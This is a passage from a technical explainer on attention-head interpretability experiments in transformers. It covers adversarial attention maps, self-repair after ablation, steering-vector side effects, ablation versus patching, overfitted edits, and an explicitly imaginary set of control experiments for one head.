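| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, uniform attention | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
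|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The adversaries support Jain and Wallace's main point. On whole film reviews, one adversary scored 0.906, as high as the original model, with clearly different attention, so the same predictions are compatible with more than one attention map. But in three of the four datasets, the adversary's weights were much worse guides for the simple network than the original's, which shows that the original weights contained real information about which words matter.

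Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original model with different random seeds. The attention maps for patients without diabetes varied a lot between seeds, so it is less surprising that a search can find a different map for these patients. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes a third position, that researchers who want to know which input words a prediction depends on should use methods built to measure that.

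Rescaling avoids part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection because the new weights still come from the model's own queries and keys. If rescaling changes the answer, the answer depends on those weights. But other attention patterns might also have produced the original answer, as the adversaries show.

### When later layers make up for an edit

A head can raise the next token's score directly, through what it writes into the residual stream, or indirectly, through later layers that use its output. The direct effect measures only the first route. The total effect is the change in the final score when an experimenter replaces the head's output and recomputes everything after it. If later layers use the head's output to raise the score further, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect.

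In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers often offset much of the effect of changing an attention layer. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts about facts, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to middle layers, later parts of the network restored about 70% of the score that the leading token had lost. In one example, after they replaced the output of layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Late feedforward layers also helped, because they normally lower the leading token's score and lowered it less when attention had raised it less.

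Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's score and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the loss, so replacing the output of a head that had raised the right token's score increased that score further.

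Some of this repair needs no backup head at all. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Replacing a head's output often shortens the stream, which makes the division smaller and so enlarges every other contribution. If S′ is the new number, and no later layer reacts, the change in the score is

(S/S′ − 1)·(original score) + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect)

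Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in length offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the offset is around 30% on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

Copy suppression is another source of repair. GPT-2 small has three heads that copy a name from earlier in a sentence. When McDougall and colleagues removed them, the copy-suppressing heads L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the repair, because they had less copying to suppress.

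The same mechanisms can mask the effect of rescaling. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's score and a later layer subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds. The score then rises by only 0.3 if sharpening doubles the head's contribution, and falls by only 0.3 if flattening removes it. An experimenter would underestimate the head's contribution either way. Rushing and Nanda point out that this matters less for finding the important heads than for measuring how important they are, since a few heads matter far more than the rest. They also report anecdotally that induction heads don't seem to be repaired.

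They also warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model into states that no input would produce. Setting a head's output to zero tends to change the length of the residual stream vector the most. Scaling the attention logits is less disruptive in one respect, because the head's output remains a weighted average of values from the actual prompt. But later layers may never have received such an average in training, and scaling every head in the model makes the problem worse.

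### When an edit reroutes later attention

Later heads can also go wrong because of an edit. Steering vectors show how this happens. Developers add such a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it more polite. Later heads compute their queries from the altered stream, so their attention changes as well. If a head's query changes by r, its logit for token a changes relative to its logit for token b by

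r·(kₐ − k_b) / √d

where kₐ and k_b are the two tokens' keys. Suppose a retrieval head prefers the right passage to a distractor by 1. If the steering vector lowers that difference by 1.5, the head now prefers the distractor, though nobody meant to change what it retrieves.

*Don't Lose Focus* found that ordinary steering vectors damage retrieval in long texts, and it attributes the damage to this kind of rerouting. For each head, its method divides the tokens into two groups, the smallest set that together receives most of the attention and all the rest. It then finds how the keys of the two groups differ and removes the matching directions from the steering vector, so that the vector no longer moves attention from the first group to the second. The method does this only in the heads most prone to such shifts. It leaves other changes in attention in place because they may be part of how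 the steering works.

Rescaling a head has a similar side effect. Its output changes by

W Σᵢ (pᵢ(c) − pᵢ)vᵢ

and the head writes this difference into the stream, where it acts on later heads like a steering vector. If sharpening one head makes a model worse at retrieval, the failure may therefore occur in a different head several layers later.

An experimenter can test this by freezing later attention at its unedited weights, as in the pattern-preserving ablations of induction heads. If the effect disappears, it came through changes in later attention. It may still be part of the edited head's normal function, since the first head in an induction circuit normally works by changing later attention. Later feedforward layers can still compensate for the edit when attention is frozen. McGrath and colleagues replaced attention at layer 23 of 32 and found that later feedforward layers accounted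 for almost all the compensation.

### Two equally sharp heads

A head's sharpness does not always show how important it is, though some researchers look for important heads this way. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear counterexample. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that predicts values in a table from example rows. It has 18 layers, each with three heads that attend between the columns of a row. In one task, every row has three random numbers a, b and c, and the model must predict a·b + c.

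In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 had the same attention entropy, 0.22 on a scale where 1 is uniform. Removing head 2 changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as removing any other head in any layer. Removing head 0 had almost no effect. Head 0 may attend sharply to something that carries little information, later layers may compensate for its loss, or its output may go unused. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but it shows that a sharp attention pattern doesn't prove the model needs the head.

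Activation patching gave different results from removal. Gupta and colleagues ran the model on corrupted inputs and restored one head's output at a time from a clean run. The largest effects for heads 0, 1 and 2 were similar, at 0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations. For head 2, patching had its largest effect in layer 6, whereas removal had mattered most in the first layer. Heads with the same number in different layers have separate weights, so it is simpler to say that removal and patching picked out different heads than to describe one head with two profiles, as Gupta and colleagues do.

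Attention patterns can still help choose which heads to test. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a vision model on attention maps from StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. From the maps alone, they could predict whether a completion would be correct 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. Removing some of the heads that this prediction relied on improved StarCoder2's accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made its performance collapse. The improvement suggests that some heads interfere with the right answer, so an edit to a head may improve performance by reducing what the head does.

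### Sharpened attention against uniform attention

Comparing a sharpened head only with its original setting can also mislead. *SPD-MetaFormer Is What You Need for Small-Data Brain Decoding* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares sharpened, ordinary and uniform attention in two models, MAtt and GBWAtt. These models classify recordings of brain activity, for example by which of four movements a person is imagining, and divide each recording into three or seven tokens.

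Both models had learned almost uniform attention, with an entropy above 99.8% of the maximum. Training them with exactly uniform weights changed their average scores by at most 0.36 points. One reason could be that their logits always lie between 0 and 1, so no token can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. Perhaps the models would benefit from selective attention if they could attend more sharply.

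Wang and colleagues retrained both models with scale factors from 1 to 1,000 and used separate validation data to choose the best factor for each person. Each row of the table averages three training runs per person.

| Model and task | Ordinary attention | Uniform attention | Tuned scale factor | Tuned minus uniform, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAtt, imagined movement | 74.7 | 75.0 | 74.1 | −0.95 (−2.40 to 0.31) |
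| MAtt, flickering lights | 64.4 | 65.5 | 66.3 | 0.76 (−0.36 to 1.88) |
| MAtt, response to errors | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 1.28 (−1.78 to 4.53) |
| GBWAtt, imagined movement | 75.4 | 75.2 | 74.8 | −0.37 (−1.45 to 0.54) |
| GBWAtt, flickering lights | 64.2 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 0.45 (−0.52 to 1.36) |
| GBWAtt, response to errors | 75.9 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 0.45 (−1.60 to 2.92) |

No tuned factor reliably beat uniform attention. At a factor of 1,000, the models scored 2.6 to 23.7 points lower than with uniform attention. In the third row, sharpening seems to add 2.3 points to MAtt's ordinary score, but making its attention uniform adds 1.0. Uniform attention therefore gave much of the apparent benefit of sharpening, and the rest could be chance.

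Wang and colleagues retrained the models for every setting, so the other weights could adapt. Their results show that these models can do the tasks without selective attention, but not whether a finished model depends on a particular head's selectivity. Testing that requires making the head's attention uniform without retraining. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes such an edit for random subsets of heads. Every token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens, which is the same as setting c to 0. The head stays active, though, and if it had attended mostly to the attention sink, it now adds an average of the whole text to the stream. A drop in accuracy could come from that unwanted signal as well as from the loss of a useful pattern.

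### Necessity and sufficiency

A head is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient, in the sense used in these experiments, if restoring its output brings the behaviour back. When either of two heads can supply an answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Removing one has no effect because the other takes over, and restoring either one in a run where both have failed brings the answer back. When the answer requires both heads, each is necessary but neither is sufficient, because removing either one destroys the answer and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

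Ablation alone can miss a head if another head can take over its role, and patching alone can miss a head that works only in combination with another. Sharpening tests whether the behaviour is sensitive to how concentrated the head's attention is. It doesn't test whether the head can be replaced or depends on another, because the head remains in place throughout.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, combined ablation and patching to find heads that respond to the amount of evidence in a prompt. They gave the language model Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each a B or a C, followed by 50 copies of A. They then measured the model's preference between two arbitrary words, "various" and "successful", as the next word. Neither word is correct, so the quantity of interest is Δ, the shift in this preference when the number of Bs goes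 from 50 to 150.

For ablation, they set the chosen heads' outputs at the last token to zero and measured the remaining shift, Δ_abl. For patching, they replaced those outputs with their averages from prompts with the other number of Bs, and measured how far the preference moved, Γ. They scored the two tests as

removal = 1 − |Δ_abl| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

and averaged recovery over both directions, from 50 to 150 and back. A score of 1 is perfect. If Δ is 2, an ablation that leaves a shift of 0.5 scores 0.75 for removal. A patch that moves the preference by 2.5 also scores 0.75 for recovery, because it overshoots.

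The researchers used both scores to search for heads and stopped at 12 of the model's 384. As a control, they edited random heads, taking the same number from each layer.

| Order of the symbols | Heads chosen | Removal | Recovery | Removal, random heads | Recovery, random heads (one direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
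| Alternating | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The chosen heads did far better than the random ones on both tests, and they also worked for numbers of Bs that the search had not used. But how well they worked depended on the order of the symbols. When Li and colleagues chose eight heads for one order and tested them on another, recovery ranged from 0.89 down to −0.84, and −0.84 is worse than no patch. Because of this dependence, it would be wrong to call any of these sets the model's counting heads.

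A test in ordinary language gave some evidence of a wider role. The prompts contained sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and the model had to say whether one state had more support than the other. Li and colleagues removed eight heads that they had chosen using only symbols and yes-or-no answers. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random heads from the same layers.

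The words "necessity" and "sufficiency" apply only to these particular tests. The rest of the network keeps running during patching, so a recovery of 0.97 doesn't mean that a single head could produce the shift on its own. Changing the number of Bs also changes their positions. Both edits replace a head's whole output, so they can't separate the effect of its attention pattern from the effect of its values. An experimenter could test the pattern alone by patching only the attention weights.

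### Choosing the edit by its result

An experimenter who tries many edits will find some that seem to work. Suppose each of 20 edits has no real benefit but changes 20 of 200 answers at random, with each change equally likely to correct an answer or make it wrong. One such edit typically changes accuracy by about two percentage points, and the best of the 20 will seem to raise it by about four. Testing that edit on new prompts removes the apparent gain.

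*Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) reports several results that disappeared when retested. In one experiment, Sadasivan tried to make small language models better at admitting uncertainty by multiplying the outputs of selected heads by a number below 1. One of five variants seemed to work, but it failed when rerun with a different random seed. In another experiment, a simple classifier trained to detect correct answers from a model's internal state scored 0.683 in cross-validation, where 0.5 is chance, but 0.516 on 193 new prompts of the same kind.

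The measure can also be misleading. Sadasivan first found that fine-tuning raised a model's score on a coding test by 15.3 points, but the test cut off answers at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the fine-tuned model scored 8 points lower than the original. An attention edit that changes the length or format of answers could produce a similar false gain.

New prompts should also be of a different type from the ones used for tuning. AdaptVis lost its largest gain for LLaVA-1.5 when it used one setting for several image sets. GPT-2's supposed fact heads also suppressed true statements.

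### Controls for one head

In an imaginary example, doubling the attention logits of one head in the middle of a model that answers questions about documents raises accuracy from 60% to 67%. The experimenter suspects that the head finds the relevant passage and that sharpening helps it do this. The table lists each control, the explanation it tests, and an invented result.

| Control | Rival explanation it tests | Accuracy for the imaginary head |
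|---|---|---|
| Double the logits of random heads in the same layer | Any edit at this depth has the same effect | 59% to 61% |
| Try a full range of c, both above and below 1 | The model is reacting to unfamiliar states, or only one lucky setting works | 55% at c = 0.5, 60% at 1, 67% at 2, 69% at 4 |
| Make the head's attention uniform | The head's output matters, but not its selectivity | 52% |
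| Double the logits but freeze attention in later layers | Later heads compensated or went wrong | 66% |
| Swap the values of the relevant passage and another passage, holding the weights fixed | The values are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which passage gets the weight | 59% at c = 1, 67% at c = 2 |
| Double the logits but hold the sink's share fixed | Sharpening only turned the head down | 60% |
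| Test unrelated tasks | The edit changes the model's behaviour in general, such as its answer format | Within half a point of the unedited model |
| Test prompts not used to choose the head or c | The experimenter tuned the edit on the outcome | 66% |

The results for random heads, unrelated tasks and new prompts show that the effect is specific to this head and this task, and that it holds on new questions. The random heads came from the same layer, which makes this a stricter control than the one for contextual heads in Llama 3.2 3B, where they came from the whole model. The smooth curve over c also makes an erratic reaction to unfamiliar states less likely. Many published experiments stop at about this point, and the experimenter could easily report a retrieval head that works better when sharpened.

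The sink control contradicts that account. Suppose the logits on a typical question are 3 for the sink, 2 for the relevant passage and 0 for another passage, as in the earlier sink example. Doubling them cuts the relevant passage's weight from 0.26 to 0.12 and raises the sink's from 0.71 to 0.88. The model therefore improved even though the head attended less to the relevant passage. Subtracting 1.11 from the sink's logit after the doubling returns the sink's weight to 0.71. The relevant passage then gets 0.29, slightly more than before the edit, but the model's whole improvement disappears.

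Swapping the two passages' values, so that the head's weight on the relevant passage brings in the other passage's content, hardly changes accuracy at either scale factor. This supports the same conclusion.

Uniform attention lowered accuracy to 52%, but this alone is not good evidence that the model needs the head's pattern, because uniform attention also raised the two passages' combined share of the weight from 0.29 to 0.67. If the head's output interferes with the answer, more of that output would do more harm. Interference would also explain why accuracy keeps rising up to c = 4, where the sink has 98% of the weight and the head adds almost nothing.

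Freezing later attention removed only one of the seven points, so most of the interference doesn't come from the head changing where later heads attend. The rest may come from the head's direct effect on the answer, or from feedforward layers that use its output.

The two accounts predict opposite effects from removing the head. If the head retrieves the passage the model needs, accuracy should fall below 60%, unless other heads compensate. If it interferes, accuracy should rise to about 69%.
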